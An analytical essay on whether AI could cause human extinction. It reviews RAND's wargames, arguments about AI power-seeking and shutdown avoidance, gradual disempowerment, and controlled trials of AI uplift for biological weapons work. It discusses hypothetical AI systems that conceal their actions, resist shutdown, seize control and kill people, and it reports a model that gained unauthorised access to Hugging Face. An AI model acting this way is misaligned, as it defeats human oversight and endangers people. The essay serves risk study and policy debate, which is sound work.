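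The researchers also concluded that AI could not at present cause the use of nuclear weapons, because command and control systems have strict safeguards. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), they said this might change if AI models enter the chain of decision or gain unauthorised access to it. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that they also distinguished "soft" disinformation, such as messages that persuade leaders a strike is necessary, from "hard" disinformation, such as manipulated technical data.

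Pathogens were harder to dismiss. The world has about 8.2 billion people, so a disease that infected everyone and killed 99.99% of them would leave 820,000 alive. Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 5,000 survivors, the disease would have to kill about 99.99994% of humanity. It would also have to reach everybody, because if only 1% of people escaped infection, 82 million would survive however lethal the disease was.

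The team nevertheless judged that near-total lethality was probably achievable in principle. The main remaining obstacle was that some communities would isolate themselves, so an AI system would have to reach them or kill them in another way. The team could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk, but did not rule it out.

The report judged that ordinary global warming would not cause human extinction, since people could retreat as far as the poles. But some industrial greenhouse gases are far more potent than carbon dioxide, and Vermeer estimates that releasing less of them, by mass, than the plastic the world makes each year could leave nowhere habitable. The report calls this "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", according to The Sociable, but adds that it is unclear how AI would be instrumental in it. If the danger lies in the gases, a government could in principle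 create it without AI, and the finding is more about industrial chemistry than about AI. An attacker would also have to run factories on an enormous scale for years without international monitors noticing.

From these scenarios the team derived four things an AI system would need in order to cause extinction:

1. the objective of causing it;
2. control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants;
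3. the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide its actions for long enough;
4. the ability to keep going without people to maintain it.

Vermeer's team concluded that a system would fail unless it met all four conditions. One that people tend to overlook is the ability to survive without maintainers. Data centres depend on electricity, spare parts and technicians, so a plague that killed the technicians would probably shut down the AI before it had killed the people on the remotest islands. Capable robots would remove this obstacle, and Vermeer considers it plausible that somebody could build a system that meets all four conditions, perhaps without intending to.

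The calculations for each scenario are also less reassuring if an attacker combines several methods, as the RAND researchers acknowledge. No single method would then have to kill everyone, and the survivors of a collapse would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

### The rebuttal to RAND

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on threats to humanity's survival, replied in *Yes RAND AI could really cause human extinction* that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI system would limit itself to three methods people already know about. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes the same point in Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*. If chimpanzees were asked how humans could wipe them out, he says, they probably couldn't give all the right answers.

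How much a failed search proves depends on how good the searchers are. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a workable route to extinction exists. If the RAND team had a 90% chance of finding such a route if it existed, their failure to find one should lower that person's estimate to about 9%. If they had only a 10% chance, the estimate should fall to about 47%. The parties disagree about how well three people can anticipate a planner far more capable than they are.

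RAND has a good reply where its findings rest on physical limits, since greater intelligence would not make 12,000 warheads cover more farmland. It could also reply that Russell's comparison could be used to defend a claim about any imaginable danger. The comparison shows that a human list of methods may be incomplete, but not that anything is missing from it. A reader who commented on the rebuttal asked for a concrete counterexample, and the Observatory did not supply a new physical method. Still, people have endangered chimpanzees partly by clearing forest for farms, which a chimpanzee listing methods of attack would probably leave out.

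The Observatory also argues that RAND measured the wrong thing, because conquerors seldom kill everyone. It cites the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed 1,150 people, about 0.013% of the Dutch population of nine million, and was followed by the country's surrender. The same share of the world's population would be roughly a million people. Once an AI system was in control, the Observatory argues, it could cause extinction by any method and at any speed.

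The example is weaker than the percentage makes it seem. A German army had already invaded the Netherlands, and the Dutch commanders who surrendered had good reason to expect more raids, so the deaths in Rotterdam reflect only a small part of the force involved. But it is still true that taking control requires much less killing than extermination does, and a system in control could much more easily command the physical systems and human helpers that RAND's conditions require. RAND could fairly answer that it set out to study extinction and that loss of control is a different subject, but that answer does not defend anyone who cites the study to show that loss of control is harmless.

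By RAND's standard, a disaster that killed eight billion people and left 800,000 alive would not count as extinction. Some RAND experts have resisted so narrow a test. At a panel described by The Debrief, Drs Boudreaux and Alstott thought AI threatened humanity's future and stressed that extinction is not the only catastrophic outcome. Drs Welburn and Kalra doubted that AI is currently an irreversible threat, and Kalra pointed to humanity's resilience.

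Vermeer ends by rejecting a precautionary halt to AI development, because people care a great deal about AI's benefits. This is a judgement about how much risk those benefits justify, which cannot be settled by calculating fallout and survivors.

### The argument that AI would seek power

RAND's team did not ask whether an AI system would ever adopt the objective they listed. The usual argument that it might is that a system could kill people without malice, as a means to another goal. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, retold in the Los Angeles Times, an AI system with the task of making as many paper clips as possible eventually turns the whole Earth into paper-clip factories and kills people because they are in the way. Vermeer says that none of RAND's scenarios could happen by accident, which is compatible with Bostrom's story because the system would kill deliberately.

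Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out a leading version of the argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In slightly simplified form, it holds that by 2070:

1. People will be able to build, at an affordable cost, AI systems that are powerful and agentic, meaning that they make plans and act on them in pursuit of goals.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
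3. It will be much harder to build aligned systems of this kind than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. This will grow until humanity as a whole has lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning one that permanently ruins humanity's future.

Carlsmith makes each premise conditional on the ones before it, so the probability of the conclusion is the product of the six premises' probabilities. If each premise had a probability of 90%, the probability of the conclusion would be 53%. At 70% each, it would be 12%. Modest differences in judgement about each premise therefore produce large disagreements about the conclusion. A low product does not show that AI is safe, since a catastrophe could happen in a way that the six premises leave out.

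### Building powerful agents and giving them the right goals

AI agents already exist, so the premise about feasibility now depends on how capable they are. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), AI would still have to get much better at long-term autonomous planning, concealment, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown before a loss of control could end humanity.

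The evidence on incentives is mixed but mostly favours Carlsmith. According to Prothom Alo, in 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to halt development if it could not control its models' risks, arguing that less cautious rivals would overtake it. But companies can evidently pause, at least briefly, since OpenAI stopped training its latest models for two weeks that August and resumed under tighter controls.

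In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that companies will build capable AI systems but deny that capability alone will make them powerful. They argue that people can limit a system's power to change its surroundings even as its capability grows. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations have to rearrange their work around it and safety-critical fields adopt new tools cautiously. They also argue that a system that misread its instructions as badly as the paper-clip maker would fail at small jobs long before anyone trusted it with a large one.

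This is a strong objection to the idea that an AI system could destroy the world by mistake. It is weaker against a system that behaves well only when people are watching, because that system's good record on small jobs is poor evidence of how it would handle large ones. The objection also assumes that AI systems have only the access people give them, but the model that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 obtained access nobody had given it.

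The alignment premise draws on two known failures of training. Developers may reward the wrong thing. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers rewarded for seeing as few dry tomato plants as possible. It learned to put a bucket over its head. Developers may also reward the right thing and still get a system with the wrong goal, like the agent that was rewarded for reaching a coin but went to the coin's old spot after it was moved. Russell extends the pattern to an imagined superintelligent system that is asked to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everybody tumours to run more trials.

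Thorstad replies that such examples show some misalignment, but far less than the argument requires. A system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned but would kill nobody. The argument requires a system that gives far too little weight to humanity's loss of power, or values some other goal so highly that the loss hardly matters by comparison. He also doubts that advanced systems would take instructions as literally as Russell imagines. When he gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the goal of curing cancer as quickly as possible and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours, the model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

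The point about degree is a good one, and defenders of the argument have not fully answered it. The exchange with GPT-4o is much weaker evidence. It shows that the model could recognise a monstrous reading of an instruction, which makes Russell's kind of misunderstanding less likely. But the premise is about what systems will pursue when they act, and a model may describe good values without acting on them, just as a swindler can explain why fraud is wrong. Tests of the model's conduct would be better evidence than its description of its values.

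### Why power might attract almost any agent

The power-seeking premise rests on a thesis that Bostrom and others call instrumental convergence. It holds that some intermediate aims, such as survival and resources, help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Thorstad objects that this conflates several claims. Even if power is useful for most goals, most agents may not seek it, because agents usually care about more than one thing. He says that money would serve many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it. An agent may also seek some power, as people do when they ask for a salary, without seeking enough to disempower humanity permanently. Carlsmith's argument depends on the strongest claim, that agents will seek that much power.

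Several researchers have tried to support the thesis with mathematical proofs. The best known is by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), who model an agent that moves between states and collects a reward in each. They define the power of a state *s* as

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)].

Here V\*(*s*) is the most reward the agent could collect from *s* onwards, R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. Power in this sense is how well placed an agent is, on average, to achieve the various goals it might have.

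Turner and colleagues prove that states with more options have at least as much power as those with fewer under most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states. For example, suppose an agent can either shut down, which leads to one final state, or carry on and choose among five others. An observer who knows nothing about its goals should think each of the six states equally likely to be its favourite, and so expect it to avoid shutdown in five cases out of six.

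Thorstad's best reply is an example he calls Dreamland. Suppose the developers replace the single shutdown state with, say, twenty connected states that the agent can never leave and in which it only counts sheep. By the same method of counting, its favourite state now lies in Dreamland in 20 cases out of 25. If the method were reliable, developers could make AI safe by adding such states. But a sensible agent would value twenty ways of counting sheep about as much as one. The number of states is therefore not a good guide to what an agent would do, and the earlier figure of five cases out of six loses most of its force as well.

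Thorstad adds that an agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. Developers do not choose goals at random, so results about random goals are weak evidence about trained systems unless training is much more haphazard than it looks. This seems right, although the critic then needs to explain which goals training does produce.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to avoid relying on randomly chosen goals. It argues that if a goal requires a system to operate for some time, shutting it down earlier makes success less likely as a matter of logic, whatever the goal is. This answers a criticism by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who found that randomly chosen desires bias a system towards particular choices but guarantee none. The logic is sound for goals of that kind, but it establishes only that shutdown makes the system less likely to achieve its goal. It does not show how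 much less likely, or whether the system has other goals that would lead it to accept shutdown.

Tarsney (2025) takes a middle position in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. He treats an agent as more powerful when it can choose from a larger set of lotteries, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. He proves that agents with random goals tend to favour power under several versions of this definition, but also that many choices cannot be ranked by power at all.

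In one of his constructions, an agent faces ten possible outcomes and must choose between two deals. The first lets it rule out one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 25%, leaving each of the others at about 8%. An agent that dreads one outcome and likes the rest equally will take the first deal. An agent that wants one outcome and is indifferent to the rest will take the second, because the first would give that outcome only an 11% chance. Neither deal offers more power in general, and an observer who does not know the agent's goals cannot predict its choice.

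The uncertainty largely disappears when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever its goals, an agent that maximises its expected success can't be in a better position than that. In a world with many competing powers, much like the present one, he thinks convergence may be of relatively little use for predicting how agents behave.

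Whether an agent has good reason to bid for power also depends on how well it can expect to do otherwise. Suppose it values its best outcome at 1 and its worst at 0, and that a successful bid yields 1 and a failed one yields 0. If it can expect 0.9 by cooperating with people, it gains from a bid only if the chance of success exceeds 90%, so it may have good reason not to try even if it would benefit from absolute power. If it can expect only 0.05, perhaps because its developers are about to replace it, a chance of more than 5% is enough.

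### From seeking power to killing people

Carlsmith's premise about disempowerment requires power-seeking to succeed against resistance. Tarsney notes that people can sometimes have power, in his sense, without fighting over it. If each friend in a group would accept any pizza another suggested, each has absolute power over the choice of pizza. But when agents want different things and refuse to defer, one can be sure of getting its way only if the others cannot stop it. According to Thorstad, Gallow points out that disempowering people could even reduce an AI system's options, because it would have fewer agents to interact with.

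The most specific recent warning came from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in September 2026 that within months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet and cause billions of dollars in damage, according to the Los Angeles Times. Other experts consider this far-fetched because the internet is so fragmented. Attacks on power grids or water systems could cost lives, but they would fall far short of disempowering humanity. To do that, an AI system would have to keep control while people disconnected machines, restored backups and used other AI systems against it. Narayanan and Kapoor rely more on layered defences of this kind than on making any single model perfectly aligned.

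Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, dismisses the doomsday arguments as science fiction and says they help leading laboratories recruit. He may be right about recruitment, but that wouldn't make the arguments wrong, so critics still need to address their premises.

Philosophers have also questioned whether the end of humanity would be a catastrophe in the required sense. Some hold that adding people who would otherwise never exist does not make the world better, and others that wiser successors might replace us. These views concern the value of a future without people and do not make the deaths of everyone now alive any less likely.

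People could lose control to AI without being killed, which is the larger gap in the argument for a report on danger to human life. Barnett and Scher (2025) take the strongest position in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. They regard loss of control as the default outcome if companies build superintelligence soon, and think it would likely result in human extinction. They refer readers to earlier work for the reasoning. The Existential Risk Observatory adds that an AI system in control would have billions of years to carry out any plan. That much time would make killing easier without giving the system a reason to kill. An argument from disempowerment to extinction must also assume that the system wants people dead, sees them as a lasting threat, or has another use for the land, energy and food they live on.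 The last of these requires the least hostility and is therefore the easiest to believe, though it assumes a system with very large ambitions.

### Losing influence without a takeover

People could also lose power without any AI system trying to take it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures have served human interests partly because they have depended on human participation. Employers need workers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI does more of this work, institutions can do well while neglecting people, and people lose their means of pressing for change. These effects reinforce each other, since companies that no longer need many workers can use their wealth to influence the laws that might have protected workers.

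Bengio and colleagues describe much the same outcome, which they call passive loss of control. The argument does not need Carlsmith's premise that misaligned systems will seek power, because the outcome could occur even if each system did exactly what its owner asked and each owner had sensible reasons for asking.

The slow spread of AI is one of Narayanan and Kapoor's main reasons for calm, but it is less reassuring about gradual disempowerment. Slow adoption gives people time to notice a hostile system and stop it, but gradual disempowerment is itself slow, and there may be no point at which something has obviously gone wrong. Gradual disempowerment would also erode one of the obstacles to extinction that RAND identified, because companies that automated power stations, mines and repair work to save money would be building the infrastructure an AI system needs to survive without people.

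The strongest objection is that people would keep their legal rights during the change. People without jobs could still vote to tax automated companies and share out the proceeds, as some states already share income from oil. But oil states are a mixed precedent. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, while many governments that live on oil revenue need little from their citizens and give them little say. The comparison suggests that strong institutions can survive such a change if they exist beforehand. Even if people did lose influence, they would die as a result only if institutions that no longer needed them also stopped feeding or protecting them, and the theory includes no estimate of how likely that is.

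### A fictional pandemic with 60 million deaths

A person could use an AI system to kill on a vast scale even if the system had no lethal objective of its own. In February 2025 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American security non-profit, and the Munich Security Conference presented a scenario of this kind to 14 senior figures from government, industry and research. In the scenario, described in *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025), extremists in an invented country pose as a biotechnology start-up, use AI tools to engineer a virus and release it. Thirteen months after doctors detect the outbreak, more than 850 million people have caught the disease and about 60 million have died.

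The death toll is the output of a model whose inputs the designers chose, rather than a forecast. Some inputs came from real outbreaks, but others came from the story, including the assumption that one infected person in ten would become severely ill. Assuming one in twenty would have roughly halved the death toll. The calculation also begins after the virus has spread around the world, so it does not estimate whether anyone would attempt such an attack or how often an attempt would fail.

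NTI has also run exercises in which AI was not the cause of the deaths. By NTI's count, a scenario from February 2020 ended with more than 50 million dead, and another, in which an attack on cattle spilled over into people, ended with more than 120 million. The tolls differ because the designers chose different stories and assumptions, so comparing them cannot show whether AI makes pandemics deadlier.

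The model can show how badly the world would cope. It assumes there are about 658,000 ventilators worldwide, while some 86 million infected people would eventually need one. It also assumes no vaccine is available until day 400. Governments could start to ease both shortages now, which would help just as much in a natural pandemic.

Participants in the discussion agreed that existing security arrangements could not handle AI-enabled biological threats. They favoured managed access, under which developers check who may use the most powerful biological tools. Restricting training data received the least support because so much of it is already public. Some participants also doubted that AI would remove every obstacle, because an attacker would still need equipment, materials and practical skill that is hard to learn from instructions.

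Euronews (2025) reported that the experts considered the scenario "entirely plausible in the coming years", though several participants described such events as having an "assumed low probability". Plausible here means that the experts saw no impossible step. An attack whose steps are all possible but uncertain can still fail almost every time.

The exercise cannot show how much of the danger came from AI, because the designers gave their extremists trained virologists and plenty of money as well as working AI tools, and did not run a version in which the same group worked without AI.

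## Controlled trials of whether AI helps people make biological weapons

Unlike NTI's exercise, a controlled trial can compare people working with and without AI, at least for parts of the work. Researchers set everyone the same task, give some people AI and others only the internet, and count how many in each group succeed.

Researchers have studied biology more than any other form of AI misuse, largely because an AI model might supply the skill an attacker lacks. A nuclear bomb requires fissile material, which governments guard. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, point out that biological threats start from naturally abundant material and common equipment, which leaves skill as one of the main barriers. Because a contagious pathogen spreads by itself, a small group that acquired the skill could do enormous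 harm.

The models' test scores added to the worry. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions about laboratory problems in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an American non-profit that evaluates AI models. But a person can know virology well and still be bad at laboratory work, so these scores did not show what a beginner could do with the model's help.

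### How an uplift trial works

Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without AI. If participants chose their own group, the most motivated might choose AI and do better for reasons unrelated to it. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in patience, talent and schooling, though in a very small trial one group can still end up with most of the talented people by chance.

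The control group gets the internet because any real attacker has it. Search engines now show AI-written answers above their results, so researchers have to block those too to keep this group from using AI.

Asking beginners to make a dangerous pathogen would be unethical, so researchers give them harmless tasks that need similar skills. The tasks also have to be moderately difficult, because AI has little room to help if nearly everyone in the control group succeeds, and there are too few successes to compare if hardly anyone in either group does.

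Finally, researchers name one main measure of success, the primary outcome, before they see any results. A long trial produces dozens of measures. If AI made no difference to any of twenty independent measures, about one would still pass the usual 5% test of statistical significance by luck, and a researcher who chose the main measure afterwards could pick that one.

### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind, which Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran from June to August 2025. The 153 participants were novices, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main laboratory methods. The researchers assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The trial consisted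 of 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

The AI group could use any of the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off. Everyone had a four-hour lesson in using AI before learning which group they were in. Both groups worked in a fully equipped laboratory but received no training there except in safety. They were given a goal for each task and had to work out how to reach it, including which materials to request from a list that contained irrelevant ones.

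Three of the five tasks together model the central part of making a virus: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Success at these three was the primary outcome. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that the stand-in virus cannot replicate by itself and that biologists generally consider it simpler to build than influenza.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped to fund the trial, but the design left little room for bias. Hong and colleagues registered the primary outcome in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each one came from. The researchers lowered the pass mark for producing the virus because they had given participants too little material to reach the original one, but they did so before finding out which group the change would favour.

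Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The table shows the other published results converted into numbers of people in the same way.

| Task | With AI (of 77) | Internet only (of 76) |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 63 | 59 |
| Growing cells | 53 | 42 |
| Assembling DNA | 12 | 14 |
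| Producing the harmless virus | 14 | 9 |
| Measuring RNA | 8 | 5 |
| All three core tasks (cells, DNA, virus) | 4 | 5 |

The P value for the primary outcome was 0.759, meaning that if AI made no difference, a result at least as favourable to AI would turn up about 76% of the time. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. Growing cells came closest (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference on that task was significant, with 51 of 64 succeeding in the AI group and 40 of 64 in the control group. This is only suggestive, because excluding people who missed sessions weakens the random assignment, and Hong and colleagues did not adjust for having tested several tasks.

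The table also helps to explain why 11 extra successes at growing cells did not improve the primary outcome. Only 12 people with AI and 14 without it assembled the DNA, so no more than that could complete all three core tasks. The AI group made its first requests for this step sooner, but the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, so the group arrived at correct requests no more often.

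### What nine successes can rule out

The trial had only nine successes in total, so its estimate of AI's effect is imprecise. Hong and colleagues estimated that the success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from 0.24 to 2.62. AI might therefore have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

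The researchers had planned for far more successes, about 14 without AI and 31 with it. Only five people in the internet group succeeded, so the AI group would have needed about 13 successes for the difference to be statistically significant. If AI really doubled the odds of success, nine or ten people would be expected to finish instead of five. The researchers calculated that a trial of this size would detect such an effect only about 36% of the time.

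The result is therefore weak evidence that AI gives no help, but much stronger evidence against the very large effect that many people expected. Specialists and forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group, or about 21 people, would succeed.

Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. It suggests that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability of some benefit. They also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and found the AI group ahead at 21 of them. These figures deserve less weight than the primary outcome because the researchers turned to them after seeing how few people had finished. The results for the steps also aren't independent, since anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. Still, the most reasonable reading is that AI helped modestly.

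Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, which makes sense for work that depends on seeing how someone holds a tool or what healthy cells look like.

Five beginners completed the core tasks in eight weeks without a teacher or AI. Marginal risk is measured against this baseline, so a finding of little uplift does not rule out a danger that already existed without AI. METR, one of whose researchers helped run the trial, considers the baseline one of the trial's most useful results, because people had disagreed widely about what novices could do unaided.

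### Larger effects on a computer

In the same month, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reported a much larger effect on work that people can do entirely at a computer. They used eight sets of difficult biology problems. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with AI and without it. Another 47 people, who could program, did longer coding and design tasks, usually one each. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

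Novices with AI answered just over 17% of questions correctly, compared with about 5% for novices with only the internet. That is a big improvement, roughly three and a half times as many correct answers, but the AI group still got more than four answers in five wrong. The odds of a correct answer, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, were 4.16 times as high with AI (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, mistakenly repeats 4.16 as a multiple of accuracy.

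Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. On one virology test, novices with AI averaged 28%, experts 22% and novices without AI 5%. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, and they might have scored higher than the novices if they had been given as much time.

The models alone often scored higher than novices using them. On a molecular biology test, novices with AI averaged 25%, while AI alone scored 49%, so a novice who simply copied the model's answers would have done better than the average participant. A test of this kind therefore largely measures how accurate the model's answers are and how far the person trusts them.

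AI gave no advantage on one long virology task, on which the internet group scored 58% and the AI group 53%. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the scientific paper on which the task was based, and they suggest that participants therefore had to read rather than search for information. If they are right, much of AI's advantage on the other tasks may have come from finding information quickly. The result on this task is less reliable than the others because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer.

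### Smaller and earlier trials

Romero-Severson and colleagues had already tried a laboratory study with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government laboratory best known for nuclear weapons. None had worked in a biology laboratory. They had to make common laboratory bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five used OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five used only the internet.

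Three people with AI and one without finished on the first attempt. After a second attempt, the totals were four with AI and three without. A chemical analysis then confirmed the protein for three people with AI and two without. The group with AI did better, but a gap as large as the one on the first attempt would appear about a quarter of the time even if AI made no difference. The staff also helped people who were stuck, so the trial does not show what either group could have done without that help.

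Romero-Severson and colleagues learned more from watching participants. In an early version of the study, participants could speak to the AI and show it their workspace on video. It kept telling them to press a red button on machines that had none. The researchers conclude that trials should concentrate on how AI helps or hinders people instead of aiming for statistical significance. Close observation is a good way to find out where the AI's help fails, but a government that wants to know how much AI raises the success rate will still need a larger trial.

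Earlier researchers mostly asked people for written plans. In RAND's 2024 red-team study, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, participants played attackers and planned a biological attack with or without AI. Plans made with one model scored slightly worse than those made with the internet alone, and plans made with another scored slightly better, but neither difference was statistically significant. Participants used public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to help, so the study tested the models' safeguards as well as their knowledge.

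In Anthropic's 2025 trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring biological weapons, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Zhang and colleagues describe the uplift from Claude as notable and report that it contributed to Anthropic's decision to put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4. After testing an earlier model that year, Anthropic had said that even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

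The British government's AI Security Institute also found that non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write feasible instructions for recreating a virus as those using only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. The institute also reported that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI. This is consistent with the Active Site result, because novices can succeed with AI without AI making them more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues place the institute's laboratory work among studies that were very small, short or both.

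### Why the results differ

Zhang and colleagues found much more uplift than Hong and colleagues, although both gave novices much the same models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The difference is more likely to come from the type of task. A written task is finished once the model has produced the answer, but in a laboratory somebody still has to carry out the instructions, notice when something is going wrong and work out why. Novices are poorly equipped to do this because they often can't tell a good answer from a bad one or think of the right next question.

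The measures of success also differ. Zhang and colleagues gave credit for each correct answer. Hong and colleagues' primary outcome required success at three tasks in a row, which makes success rare and any effect hard to detect. Suppose a beginner has a 40% chance of completing each of three independent tasks. About 6% of beginners will complete all three. If AI raises the chance to 55% on two of the tasks and leaves the third unchanged, about 12% will. A trial the size of Active Site's would usually miss this effect, even though AI had nearly doubled the number of people who finish.

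The model's generation and safeguards probably matter more for the written plans. RAND found almost no effect with early public models that refused some requests. About a year later, Anthropic found a notable effect with a stronger model that did not refuse. Since both factors changed at once, the two studies cannot show how much each contributed.

### Whether newer models have changed the answer

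A fair objection is that all these models are out of date. Companies released new frontier models four times while Active Site's trial was under way, according to METR. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, whereas a company may have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. METR therefore proposes running large trials about twice a year to check whether quicker tests are reliable. This would work for a company that can tighten its safeguards after a worrying result, but it would be too late for a model that people have already downloaded.

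Higher test scores since 2025 do not show whether a new trial would have a different result, because models already outscored most experts before the Active Site trial began, and that did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers. Progress on the particular errors that held beginners back might change the result. Assembling DNA was the bottleneck, partly because of wrong sequences. A model that got the sequences right could multiply the number of people who finish by much more than 1.42, even if it were no better at teaching them to handle cells.

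The newest trials suggest that AI is getting steadily better at helping people write plans for making biological weapons. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published with the model in April 2026, describes a trial in which biologists with PhDs had 16 hours to write complete instructions for producing a difficult virus. Graders checked each plan for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. The 12 people with the new model averaged 4.3 of these failures, compared with 6.6 for the ten people with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Six people with only the internet did significantly worse than the group with the new model.

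Every plan had at least two critical failures. A plan with four would still fail, though it would need fewer corrections than one with seven. The averages are also imprecise. Participants using Claude Opus 4.5, an older model than Opus 4.6, averaged 5.6 critical failures in a previous round, in which they could spread their hours over an extra day. Unless the newer model was really worse, differences of about one failure between such small groups may come from the participants or the conditions.

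In June 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 to five teams, each with a biologist, someone with operational experience and a skilled user of AI, and asked them to plan a catastrophic attack. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps. There was no internet-only group, so the reported uplift relies on the teams' own estimates of what they would have managed without the model. Such estimates are not always reliable, as Active Site's participants showed when their opinions of AI moved in opposite directions.

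Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November by an American AI company, describes a small trial in which novices again wrote plans for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Outside specialists helped to choose the 14 points on which the plans were judged. Unusually, the trial compared Reflection's Beam with Kimi K3, an existing model from the Chinese company Moonshot, instead of with the internet. This is a sensible way to estimate the effect of releasing one more model, but it cannot show how much either model helps. Reflection has also begun laboratory trials for more capable models, and these trials should be more informative than another comparison of written plans.

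### Whether trained people gain more than novices

Almost all the laboratory evidence concerns beginners, who may be the wrong people to study. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that someone with university training in biology could gain more from AI than a beginner, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. AI would mainly help specialists work faster, since they already have the basic skills.

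Limited evidence mostly suggests that AI helps people more if they already have relevant expertise. In a 2024 trial by OpenAI, access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of experts' plans by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and that of students' plans by 0.25. Neither increase was statistically significant, so the difference between them is uncertain too. In September 2026 tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that users who knew how to challenge the model's errors tended to catch them, while others carried them forward. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior biology experience changed the effect of AI, but they had deliberately recruited people with very little of it.

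AI may also help trained people work outside their speciality. Anthropic tested this with a benign task, protecting a rice crop from an imaginary engineered disease. In June, three specialists in plant disease and three general microbiologists were each paired with an expert in using AI. Two of the three generalist pairs did better than all three specialist pairs. The pairs finished in 16 hours, and expert graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

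When Anthropic repeated the exercise in September with five pairs, the specialists did slightly better, although the graders could not reliably tell whose work was whose. With so few pairs, a single strong one can change the order, but the gap between specialists and generalists was small both times. Every pair used AI, so the exercises cannot show whether AI narrowed the gap. The pairs also designed a crop defence only on paper, so the exercises did not test the laboratory work at which most of Active Site's participants failed.

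Whether untrained or trained people matter more depends partly on how many of each would attempt an attack. Suppose 1,000 untrained people would try, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and ten trained people would try, each with a 1 in 20 chance. If AI doubled the untrained people's chances, the expected number of successful attacks would rise by 0.1. It would rise by the same amount if AI improved the trained people's chances by only a fifth. A modest uplift for trained people could therefore be as dangerous as a large one for untrained people, and detecting the smaller uplift would require a much larger trial.

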